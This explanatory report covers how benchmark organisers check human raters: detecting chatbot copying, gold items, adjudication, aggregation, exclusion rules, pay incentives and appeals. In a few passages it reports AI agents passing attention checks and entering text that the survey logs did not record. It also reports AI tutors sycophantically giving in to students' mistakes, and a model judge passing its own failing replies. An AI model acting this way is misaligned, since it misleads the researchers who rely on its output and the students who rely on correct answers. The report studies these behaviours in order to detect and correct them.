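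The example assumes that the organiser's AI gives the same verdicts as the copiers' chatbot. If Chloe and Dan share a chatbot that disagrees with the organiser's AI on 20% of the items in each group, they still match on every item. But Chloe's verdict on one item matches Dan's on a different item in the same group only 68% of the time, so their score with each other is 0.32, higher than Ana and Ben's. The method therefore requires honest raters to have more in common with one another, after accounting for the AI's verdicts, than copiers have with one another or with honest raters. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally held when the organiser and the copiers used the same model. They suggest that an organiser who doesn't know the copiers' model calculate the score with each likely model and use the lowest result.

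The method also assumes that a cheating rater either judges an item honestly or enters a verdict without judging it, by copying or guessing, so it doesn't guarantee protection against a rater who forms an opinion and then deliberately blends it with the AI's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ratings of social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of LLM answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied an LLM, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common verdict. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores above a randomly chosen cheater. On the LLM comparisons, their method had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. On the comments, the best alternative came within 0.02 of their method's AUC. In nearly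 all the tests, the method beat the version without the AI adjustment even when it had AI verdicts on only half the items.

Even with an AUC of 0.85, a cheater outscores an honest rater 15% of the time, so a low score can't prove that someone cheated. The cheaters were simulated, and the tests treated all the original raters as honest, though some may not have been. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, all now outdated. Stronger models may match human verdicts more closely, which would leave less human agreement for the method to find.

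The score also can't distinguish a copier from an honest rater who independently reaches the AI's verdicts. Permitted assistance causes the same problem, because a rater who asks a chatbot to explain a legal term and then makes up her own mind may legitimately move closer to the AI's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues leave separating useful assistance from cheating to future work. The method also needs several raters per item, which Arena's votes don't provide.

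### Comparing the practical options

AI agents can pass ordinary attention checks, so an organiser needs other ways to discourage or detect AI use. Each has drawbacks for honest raters.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How a rater can avoid detection | Cost to honest raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | Who admits to using AI | Ignore the rules and deny it | Very low, if the rules allow useful tools |
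| Written reasons | Wording close to a chatbot's or another rater's | Ask the chatbot for a short, plain reason | More time per item, especially in a second language |
| Process logs | Copying, pasting and leaving the page | Photograph the screen with a phone | Less privacy |
| Identity checks | One person with several accounts | Pass the check, then use a chatbot | Handing over documents and face video |
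| Supervised sessions | Most chatbot use | Difficult | Fixed hours and being watched |

Clear rules are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people to none, which could be chance. The request did affect some AI agents. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent refused the survey in all 30 attempts after reading the request, while Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a trial comparing the effects of pay, technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties, but it has no results yet.

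Benchmark organizers should tell raters which uses of AI and other tools are allowed. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving concrete examples and asking people to disclose what they used. Organizers might allow a dictionary, a search engine and grammar correction, but forbid asking a chatbot which answer is better. A total ban is harder on people working in a second language. In the OpenAI projects, for instance, reviewers could not even use Grammarly or AI translation for their comments.

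If raters give written reasons for their ratings, the organiser can compare the text across raters. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one question had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and were more alike in meaning. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". Such differences between groups don't show that a particular person used AI, since plenty of people would call a ball a sphere. An organiser can limit the extra work by asking for a reason on one item in ten, chosen at random.

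Process logs have the best evidence for detecting AI use in written work, but they are less useful for ratings. A rater can read a chatbot's answer on another device and then vote with one click, so there is no paste to log. Tracking when raters leave the page is a poor substitute. Xu and Malkin found that it produced many false positives and false negatives, and a conscientious rater may leave to check a fact. Claude's agent also entered text without triggering the keyboard or paste events that Xu and Malkin's logs recorded.

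Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. They estimated that at least 27% still used AI, well below the 84% they had flagged without the block, but the two estimates relied on different signs of AI use. They recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use.

Logging can also become intrusive. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries against Scale AI over Outlier, its platform for freelancers who produce training data. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Workers also had to submit identity documents and face video. *The people training AI say they're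 being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing. An organiser can collect much less, for example by recording only that a rater pasted text and how long the text was.

Identity checks can stop one person from opening several accounts. In Xu and Malkin's main survey, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may mean that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were coordinating or were the same person. But an identity check can't show whether the account holder made the judgements.

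Supervision is the most direct protection, though none of these studies measured how much it reduces AI use in rating. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory sessions or supervised online work when authentic human judgement is crucial, and one researcher in their survey preferred a small in-house group with random checks. Such groups usually cost more and are less varied than an open crowd. Celebi and colleagues propose two-stage recruitment as a cheaper compromise. They use a first study to find reliable participants and invite only them to the main one, though those participants could still start using AI later.

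Supervising a small random sample of the work can also show how widespread copying is. Suppose raters' verdicts match a chatbot's 70% of the time in supervised sessions and 76% of the time on similar items at home. If copiers match the chatbot every time, about 20% of the ratings made at home are copied, because 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. This method doesn't require keystroke records, and nobody has to accuse an individual rater. However, it needs several hundred ratings in each setting, and the estimate will be wrong if people judge differently when someone is watching.

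## Combining the checks with the scoring

After the checks raise flags, the organiser still has to decide which ratings to count. Organisers usually apply the checks in layers, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Layer | When it runs | What it catches that earlier layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | When a rater submits a task | Blank, duplicate or impossibly fast work |
| Gold and agreement checks | After each batch | Raters who read the items but judge them badly |
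| Second look at flagged and randomly chosen work | After each batch | Errors on items unlike the gold ones, and sound raters with a false flag |
| Adjudication | When two verdicts conflict | Which of the two verdicts is right |
| Aggregation | After the last batch | Differences in severity or accuracy among the raters who remain |
| Ranking test | Before publication | Results that depend on the decisions made in the other layers |

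Running the simplest checks first saves adjudicators work. A rater who clicks at random on 15 pass-or-fail overlap items will disagree with the other rater on seven or eight of them, and an adjudicator would have to settle each of these false disputes. Raters who pass one check still need the next, however. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one candidate passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 on one question.

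Gold items and planted errors must not count towards the models' scores. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of reference translations, drops the items in which contest organisers had planted errors, because these items measure the raters' vigilance rather than the quality of the translations.

### Four treatments of a doubtful rating

The organiser can keep a doubtful rating, give it less weight, exclude it or have someone else repeat it. Suppose attentive raters prefer model A in 60% of comparisons, and a rater who clicked at random supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. If the organiser keeps those 200 ratings at full weight, model A's expected win rate falls from 60% to 59%.

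| Treatment of the 200 ratings | Expected win rate for A | Standard error, percentage points | Extra ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 59.0% | 1.10 | 0 |
| Count each as half a rating | 59.5% | 1.11 | 0 |
| Exclude | 60.0% | 1.15 | 0 |
| Re-rate | 60.0% | 1.10 | 200 |

Exclusion leaves some items without a rating, although it looks like the best value. If the excluded rater had most of the difficult items, the remaining set is easier than the one the organiser designed. Re-rating fills these gaps. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), a study of speech models, each task contained four recordings to judge and one attention check. When a rater failed the check, the researchers rejected the whole task and gave it to someone else.

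The table also depends on the flag being right. If the rater was honest, keeping the ratings does no harm, while excluding them wastes money and may remove a minority view, so it makes sense to keep them when the flag is weak evidence. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) recorded unusually fast sessions but had only one automatic exclusion for speed, a four-minute minimum fixed in advance, which every participant met. Down-weighting suits cases where the evidence is stronger but not conclusive, especially when the organiser can estimate the rater's accuracy.

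If a rater redoes an item, the first judgement should stay on record, as it does in Zouhar and Kocmi's Pearmut.

### Adjudicators and AI second readers

An adjudicator should judge the disputed item without seeing the earlier verdicts or the names of the models. The form also needs a "cannot decide" option. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used such a procedure to find out whether two AI judges had made real errors on public benchmarks or the benchmarks' labels were wrong. A team member judged 183 selected items without seeing the labels or the AI verdicts. On 163 of these items, at least one AI judge had contradicted the label.

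The team had planned for a second person to do the same, but used another language model instead and recorded the change. The human and the model disagreed on 39 items, and one of the researchers decided those. In the end, 36 of the 183 items had no decisive answer.

Correcting the labels reversed the ranking of the two AI judges on HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether an answer agrees with a supplied text. Both judges had contradicted the original label on 26 of the 240 items in this part of the study, and the final human verdict supported the judges on 24 of them. With the corrected labels, GPT-6's score rose from 86.7% to 98.3%, and the score of JEV, a much cheaper judge, rose from 87.5% to 95.8%. But the reviewers looked at only six items on which both judges had matched the label, so any labels that were wrong in the judges' favour mostly stayed in place, and the corrected scores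 are probably too high. Li and colleagues treat them as a sensitivity check.

An AI grader can judge every item cheaply, and the organiser can have a second person review the items where the AI and the human rater disagree. Suppose the human is wrong on 10 of every 100 pass-or-fail items and the AI on 15, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 22 items, which will include 8.5 of the human's 10 errors on average. But if the AI makes the same mistake on six of the human's 10 errors, the disagreements will include only the other four.

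Checking a random sample of the items that raters agreed on shows roughly how many errors they share. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), two AI judges assessed 4,529 replies from AI tutors. A reply failed if the tutor gave in to a student who insisted on a mistake. The judges disagreed on 530 replies, and the researchers decided that 520 of these were failures. They also checked 98 usable replies that both judges had passed and found 10 more failures. Both judges had passed about 3,900 replies, so at that rate they missed about 400 failures, and the true failure rate would be about 23% instead of the reported 14%. Because the check covered only 98 replies, the number missed could be from 200 to 700.

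GPT-5.2 was both one of these judges and one of the tutors. It passed all 322 of its own replies that the final labels counted as failures. Favouritism may not be the main reason, since it also passed 200 of the other tutor's 210 failures. Even so, a model should not be the second reader for its own answers.

AI readers are also less useful for fine distinctions. Almaghout and colleagues used F1 scores to measure agreement between error marks on translations. On minor errors, human raters scored 0.33 against one another, while four language models scored between 0.12 and 0.17 against the humans. An organiser who sent every disagreement between the AI and a human over minor errors to an expert would mostly pay for the expert to review the AI's mistakes.

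Disagreement can also indicate a fault in the instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) ranks the categories in a labelling guide by how much several models disagree about them, so that experts can focus on the ones that cause the most disagreement.

The organiser also needs a rule for disputes that the adjudicators can't settle. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people review items on which two AI models and the original label did not all agree. If the two people still disagreed after a second round, a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two people decided the answer. This rule is a poor choice for a benchmark that scores the same models, because on a yes-or-no question the two people's votes cancel out and the models' answer wins whenever they agree with each other.

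### Revising earlier error marks

When raters mark error spans, a second rater can revise the first one's marks instead of starting again. *MQM Re-Annotation* tests this with 18 professional translators, who used the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) marking scheme. Three translators first marked each passage separately. One of the three then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of them also revised marks from one of two automatic systems. The translators did not know where the marks came from.

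The table gives the Chinese–English results as percentages of the marks that were there at the start.

| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Another translator | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23% | 29% | 174% |

The main benefit was finding missed errors, even when translators reread their own work. Revision also increased agreement between separate groups of translators. In English–German, two translators who had each marked the text once agreed in about 57% of cases on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. After people outside the other group revised each set of marks, agreement rose to about 65%. In Chinese–English it rose from about 53% to 57%. These gains took two rounds of work instead of one, and the study doesn't test whether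 a second independent rating would have helped as much for the same money.

Starting from automatic marks required only one round of human work. It raised agreement with the revised human marks by 0.2 to 5 percentage points and took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

The second rater may accept the existing marks even when they are wrong, as a minority of the translators often did with the false marks planted in the study. An organiser who uses this method should plant some false marks in every batch and should not take the starting marks from a model under test.

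### Estimating raters' accuracy and the true answers together

If several people rate each item, the simplest way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote. But a majority vote treats all raters as equally reliable. Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy prefers answer A, and two raters with 60% accuracy prefer answer B. The majority chooses B. To weigh the verdicts by accuracy, the organiser calculates how likely these three votes would be in each case, assuming that A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand:

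- if A is better: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if B is better: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of A.

This calculation requires each rater's accuracy, which the organiser may not know. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from the late 1970s, estimates it from the ratings. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of labelled videos, used the method in the following steps:

1. Estimate the right answer to each item from the raters' verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
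2. Compare each rater's verdicts with these answers to estimate the rater's error rate.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing or reach a set limit.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 34 pairs, Ana is outvoted on 18, and Ben and Chloe are outvoted on 24 each. Measured against the majority, Ana is right 82% of the time and the other two 76%. Running steps 3 and 2 once more changes the estimates to 78% for Ana and 70% for the others, which widens the gap. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 60% and 60%. The method can identify Ana as the best rater because Ben and Chloe each agree with her on 58 pairs but with each other on only 52.

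On each of the 18 pairs where Ana is outvoted, the odds are now 4 to 1 that she is right. If the estimates are correct, majority voting gets 79% of the pairs right and Dawid–Skene gets 90%, the same as following Ana every time. Real data are noisier, and 100 pairs are too few to estimate accuracies this precisely.

The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each verdict for each true answer, so it can represent someone who recognises good answers but misses bad ones. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the "two-coin" model when there are two verdicts, and calls the version with a single accuracy for each rater the "one-coin" model. An extension called GLAD also accounts for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's formula for the chance of a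 correct verdict as 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the method's key assumption, which is that the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose Ben and Chloe copy their verdicts from one chatbot that is right 60% of the time. Their two votes for B should then count as one, so the correct odds for A are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. But the method treats their votes as independent. Because Ben and Chloe always agree, they always form the majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 58%. It therefore accepts the chatbot's verdict on every pair and gets 60% right, although Ana alone would have got 90%.

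Gold items can expose this failure but may not prevent it. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, fixes the answers to its gold items and uses each rater's results on them as initial estimates of that rater's error rates. But in the copying example, if 10% of the pairs were gold, the other 90% would still pull the estimates the wrong way, to about 96% for Ben and Chloe and 61% for Ana. The organiser should compare the final estimates with each rater's accuracy on the gold items. A rater who gets 60% of the gold items right but has an estimated accuracy of 96% is probably copying or sharing someone else's error.

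The method also assumes that a rater's behaviour stays constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out, so its results can be wrong if that behaviour changes over time. It assumes that each item has one true answer too, which makes it unsuitable for matters of taste. The method would change little on most leaderboards, because most items have only one rating.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the scores

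An organiser who knows how each exclusion affects the ranking can bias it even if there is a reasonable case for each one. Suppose models A and B are equally good, 20 raters cast 50 votes each, and ten of them show borderline signs of carelessness. If the organiser removes the five of those ten whose votes favour B most, A's win rate rises from 50% to about 51.7% on average, a lead of 12 Elo points.

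The rules should therefore be written down before anyone sees the models' scores, and they should cover the thresholds, the order of the checks, the treatment of each kind of flag and the handling of ties. The choice of tie rule can affect the ranking. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied comparisons of six models in which two experts judged each item and disagreed half the time. Under four of the five conventions Jha tried for handling these splits, expert and crowd ratings produced the same ranking, but the fifth moved four of the six models.

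If a rule turns out to be unworkable, the organiser can change it, record the reason and report the results under both versions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives its main results under three exclusion rules, which keep between 156 and 165 people.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the exclusions

The most direct test is to recalculate the ranking under each reasonable set of rules. A harsher test is to find the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* describes a fast way to find such votes. For two models with similar scores, the method uses a formula to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. It then removes the votes that contribute most, recalculates all the ratings and checks whether the order has changed.

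| Benchmark | Votes removed to change the leader | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, one version of GPT-4 lost one vote to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

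If removing a few votes changes the top model, this mainly shows that the leaders are too close to separate, not that the votes were bad. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top team in that dataset, although no rater judged those games. MT-bench was more robust, perhaps because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions, but it also had only six models. A benchmark that passes the test is not necessarily safe, since the search is approximate and can miss a set of votes that would change the ranking. The organiser should not use the list of influential votes to decide which ratings to exclude, because that would mean choosing exclusions by their effect on the result.

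A third test replaces the whole pool of raters. Jha compared crowd workers with experts on 2,885 items where the members of each group agreed among themselves. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items, yet they ranked the six models in the same order. Jha attributes the matching rankings mostly to the gaps between the models' win rates. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, so any two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places. With the same spread of win rates, the chance that at least one model would change rank is 28% for six models, 86% for ten and almost 100% for twenty.

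### One batch from start to finish

In this invented batch, 40 raters each compare 50 pairs of answers from models X and Y, which makes 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 (10%) are on gold pairs. The other 1,800 cover 1,500 ordinary pairs. Two raters see 300 of those pairs (20%), and one rater sees each of the other 1,200. Each rater has 5 gold pairs, 15 shared pairs and 30 unshared ones. A pair on which the two raters disagree counts as half a win for each model. Before any checks, X has 739 wins out of 1,500, or 49.3%.

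At submission, the organiser finds that Rater 7 chose the left answer every time and made 44 of the 50 choices in less than the minimum time. The organiser discards these ratings and has others judge the 30 unshared pairs. The 15 shared pairs still have one rating each.

**Gold and agreement.** The gold rules use each rater's last 20 gold pairs, which come from four batches. Rater 19 got 11 right, below the exclusion limit of 13, so the organiser replaces that rater's ratings from this batch in the same way. Rater 12 got 15 right, which is low enough for a second look. Raters 24 and 31 also get a second look because they matched their colleagues on only 36 and 35 of their last 60 shared pairs, while the normal rate of 80% would be 48.

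An expert reviews 20 ratings from each of these three raters and 100 randomly chosen ratings of unshared pairs from the others. Rater 12's ratings are sound, and Rater 24 had checked figures that other raters accepted without checking, so the organiser keeps both sets. Rater 31 had almost always chosen the longer answer, usually Y's, so the organiser replaces those ratings. The expert also disagrees with six of the 100 randomly chosen ratings.

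A second expert adjudicates the six disputed ratings and the 51 shared pairs on which the remaining raters disagree. X wins 27 of the 51 pairs. The expert reverses four of the six ratings, two in favor of X and two against it.

| After this layer | Ratings discarded | New judgements | X's wins | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 739 | 49.3% |
| Submission | 45 | 30 | 740.5 | 49.4% |
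| Gold and agreement | 45 | 30 | 753 | 50.2% |
| Second look | 45 | 190 | 762.5 | 50.8% |
| Adjudication | 0 | 57 | 764 | 50.9% |

Each pair counts once. Rater severity needs no correction because the raters made pairwise choices. The organiser doesn't use Dawid–Skene because 1,245 of the 1,500 pairs have only one rating.

X has moved from second place to first, but the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 48.4% to 53.5%, and removing 29 of its wins would put Y ahead again. X also keeps its lead if the organiser excludes either Rater 19 or Rater 31, but its win rate falls to about 49.5% if both remain. The organiser reports the two models as tied and publishes the win rates from before and after the checks.

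## Deciding what to do about a flagged rater

The organiser of the example batch has settled which ratings to replace, but still has to decide which of the flagged raters should go on rating. A sensible order after an alert starts with the steps that do a sound rater the least harm:

1. Check the item. If raters who do well elsewhere also miss it, correct or retire it and cancel the alert.
2. Check the instructions and the rating screen for recent changes, poor translations or faults.
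3. Read a sample of the rater's ordinary work, mixed with other people's and without names.
4. Ask the rater how they understood the criterion, and clarify it.
5. Retrain the rater, with pay, and test them on new items.
6. Pause the rater's access if their errors continue or could do serious damage.
7. Remove the rater, with a written reason and a way to appeal.

Rater 7 chose the left answer every time and usually worked too fast. A page on which the right-hand answer failed to load could explain both signs, so the organiser should first check what the rater saw on screen. Rater 31, who nearly always chose the longer answer, may have thought that more detail was always better, and the organiser would learn this from step 4. For Raters 12 and 24, the organiser closes the alert and records that their work was sound, so that nobody later counts the alert as a first offence.

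Instructions come early in the list because they can matter more than effort. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), 307 people judged whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. People given precise rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, got 85.6% right, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Rules without the details raised this only to 76.8%, so a vague clarification may not help much.

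The researchers had set the correct answers by the precise rules, so the second group lost marks partly for not knowing a definition nobody had given them. A flagged rater may have lost marks for the same reason. Some participants could earn a bonus by getting at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers right. Someone with 85.6% accuracy passes this test 84% of the time, and someone with 74.9% accuracy passes it 52% of the time.

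### When the evidence justifies removal

Removing a sound rater and keeping a poor one are both costly, and the organiser should compare the costs before setting a threshold. Suppose that keeping a poor rater for another month costs £200 more than replacing them. Removing a sound one costs £300 for recruitment and training, and the rater loses £500 of income. Removal is then worthwhile only if the probability that the rater is poor exceeds

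800 / (800 + 200) = 80%

An organiser who ignores the rater's lost income would remove people at 60%.

One signal rarely gives that much certainty. If 10% of raters are poor, and a signal flags half of the poor raters and 5% of the sound ones, a flagged rater has a 53% chance of being poor. If a second, independent signal with the same error rates also flags the rater, the chance rises to 92%. But requiring both signals catches only a quarter of the poor raters in a given round, and the rest stay until a later one.

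The calculation fails if the two signals have a common cause. For example, one mistranslated instruction can lower both a rater's gold accuracy and their agreement with other raters, so the second signal adds almost no evidence. A better pair is low accuracy on clear gold items and errors found by a reviewer who checks the rater's ordinary work without knowing whose it is.

Working time is a weak second signal. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, time spent had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of true labels a worker found and 0.036 with the share of the worker's labels that were right. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), people who took longer judged some items better, others worse and others equally well. *Much Ado About Time* did use time and two other measures to flag outliers, but examined each flagged worker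 by hand before blacklisting anyone.

Removals can be rare when the entry test is demanding. In the project described in *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took the test, and 145 passed and went on to work. The organisers later blocked one of them for repeatedly failing gold items. That person had an average F1 score of 0.62 over 24 abstracts, compared with 0.764 for the average worker.

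### Working conditions behind poor ratings

A rater may also do poor work because of the conditions the organiser or an agency has set. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the most detailed account of how US raters see this problem. For this report, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025.

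The union organises these workers and campaigns for better terms. It tested the questionnaire on its members and then recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The respondents also included writers and content moderators, so the percentages don't describe US raters in general.

Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Sixty-nine percent had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of them said it was often too short for accurate work. One rater described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. Another had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback.

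Thirty-one percent reported a suspension, though the text also has "nearly a quarter" for this figure. Of those suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, lost access for three months and got what looked like a template email from support. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that an automated flag was the only reason for the suspension.

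The Guardian reported in 2025 that contracted raters on Google's AI projects had their time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15. Bloomberg had already reported that raters of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Google says it does not employ these raters. In a story on dismissals among them, HR Grapevine (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the contractor GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Other companies replied to a study of data-work suppliers by the research organisation SOMO, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offered counselling,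 and Scale AI said its work was flexible and on demand.

An organiser can test whether the time limit is causing errors by comparing gold accuracy on short and long items. If the whole pool gets 90% of the short items right but only 70% of the long ones, retraining individuals is unlikely to help. Removing the limit for a random half of the pool would separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of item difficulty.

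Not every time limit does harm. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024), 30 people had between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds to look at a picture of a dog before naming its breed, and the limit had less effect as viewing time grew. Reading two long answers is a very different task. A study the paper cites is a closer comparison: students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and declined under severe pressure.

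### How raters respond when pay depends on a measure

Raters adapt to whatever determines their pay or access, so rewarding agreement gives them a reason to guess what others will say. For example, a rater may spot a factual error in the longer of two answers but expect 70% of colleagues to miss it and choose that answer. If they are right, an honest verdict will match a random colleague 30% of the time, and a dishonest one 70%. The organiser loses the most valuable rating if the rater goes along with the majority. Agreement is therefore better used to start a review than to set pay.

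If pay depends on accuracy, raters can earn more by skipping hard items. Someone who gets 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones right scores 80% on an even mix, but 95% after skipping all the hard ones. The organiser should therefore log skipped items and compare raters on items of similar difficulty. Banning skips, however, can force raters to judge answers they don't fully understand. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recount that Google had encouraged raters to skip answers that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

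Speed checks and hourly pay both encourage raters to work slowly. A rater can leave an item open to look careful, and Lim and colleagues note that paying by time gives workers a reason to inflate their time.

Even a good gold test can lead raters to work only hard enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rater who receives a bonus for passing such a test and chooses how hard to work. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a rater who could reach 95% accuracy eases off to 83%. With 20 gold items, this rater fails about a quarter of the time, so easing off is risky. With 1,000 gold items over a long project, the rater passes more than 99% of the time. More gold items make the test more precise, but they also let the rater judge more exactly how little effort is enough. The organiser should therefore set the pass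 mark at the accuracy they want, not below it.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats monitoring and bonuses as complements that need to be designed together. The experiments on pay have mixed results. In the wheelchair study, people who could earn the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the others, and took 27% longer per image. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for those with precise rules, perhaps because extra effort does little for someone who doesn't know what counts as correct.

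In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested several arrangements on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. Each photograph contained one to 14 faces, and the score measured how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One flat rate for up to seven faces, a higher one for more | 73.7 |
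| The flat rates, with feedback after gold items | 75.5 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Small basic payment, with a later bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |

Both pay schemes lowered quality. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers did not want to do extra work for a bonus they had only been promised. When pay rose with the number of faces in a photograph, workers took the best-paid photographs first.

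### What to tell raters and what to keep private

Of the standard methods in that study, only feedback raised quality. An improved version, which adjusted how often the gold items appeared and added warnings and bonuses, scored 7.5% above the flat-rate baseline. Raters also want feedback. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that rejected work came with no explanation, and asked how anyone could improve without one.

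Feedback can also distort judgement. In *Human biases in body measurement estimation* (2020), people who guessed the height and weight of strangers became slightly more accurate after learning the right answers, but the previous example influenced their next guess. Similarly, a rater who has just learned that a long answer was wrong may become too suspicious of the next long one. An organiser should therefore give feedback on several varied items together.

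The purpose of the feedback also matters. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* draws on research in call centres, where workers who received automated feedback as coaching could adopt the suggestions that made sense. When managers used the same kind of feedback to evaluate performance, it often lost its context and the results became arbitrary.

The case for secrecy is that gold items and signs of AI use stop working as checks once raters know them. Platforms give a similar reason for not explaining suspensions. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that withholding explanations punishes good people along with bad ones.

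Raters should know that checks exist, because people work less carefully when they expect nobody to look at their work. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked cells in images, and those told that their work would be discarded were 7.2% less accurate.

The organiser can tell raters most of what they need to know without revealing the checks. It can publish the criteria, the pass marks and the consequences of failing, and give feedback on practice items or on gold items it is about to retire. It can keep the current gold items and the detection signals private. A rater suspected of using AI can still see which ratings are in question and explain how they reached them.

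### Appeals and the people who decide them

If a flagged rater can't see all the evidence, a reviewer who can should decide the appeal. That reviewer should not have raised the flag or be responsible for meeting the project's output targets. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without the worker's business expertise had marked their work down, and that managers advised them to raise their average by producing more good work instead of dealing with the appeal. The union and TechEquity call for fair, independent and swift appeals. A deadline of a few working days, and back pay for anyone who wins, would prevent a mistaken flag from costing a rater months of income.

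Confidentiality agreements can block this route. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study of data work in Asia and Africa, finds that these agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harms or seeking recourse. An organiser can exempt appeals and reports of faulty instructions from the agreement, but it also needs to protect people who complain. HR Grapevine reported that Ricardo Levario, a senior rater on Google projects, said he lost his job days after filing a whistleblower complaint. He had also continued to use the workers' online forums before he was dismissed.

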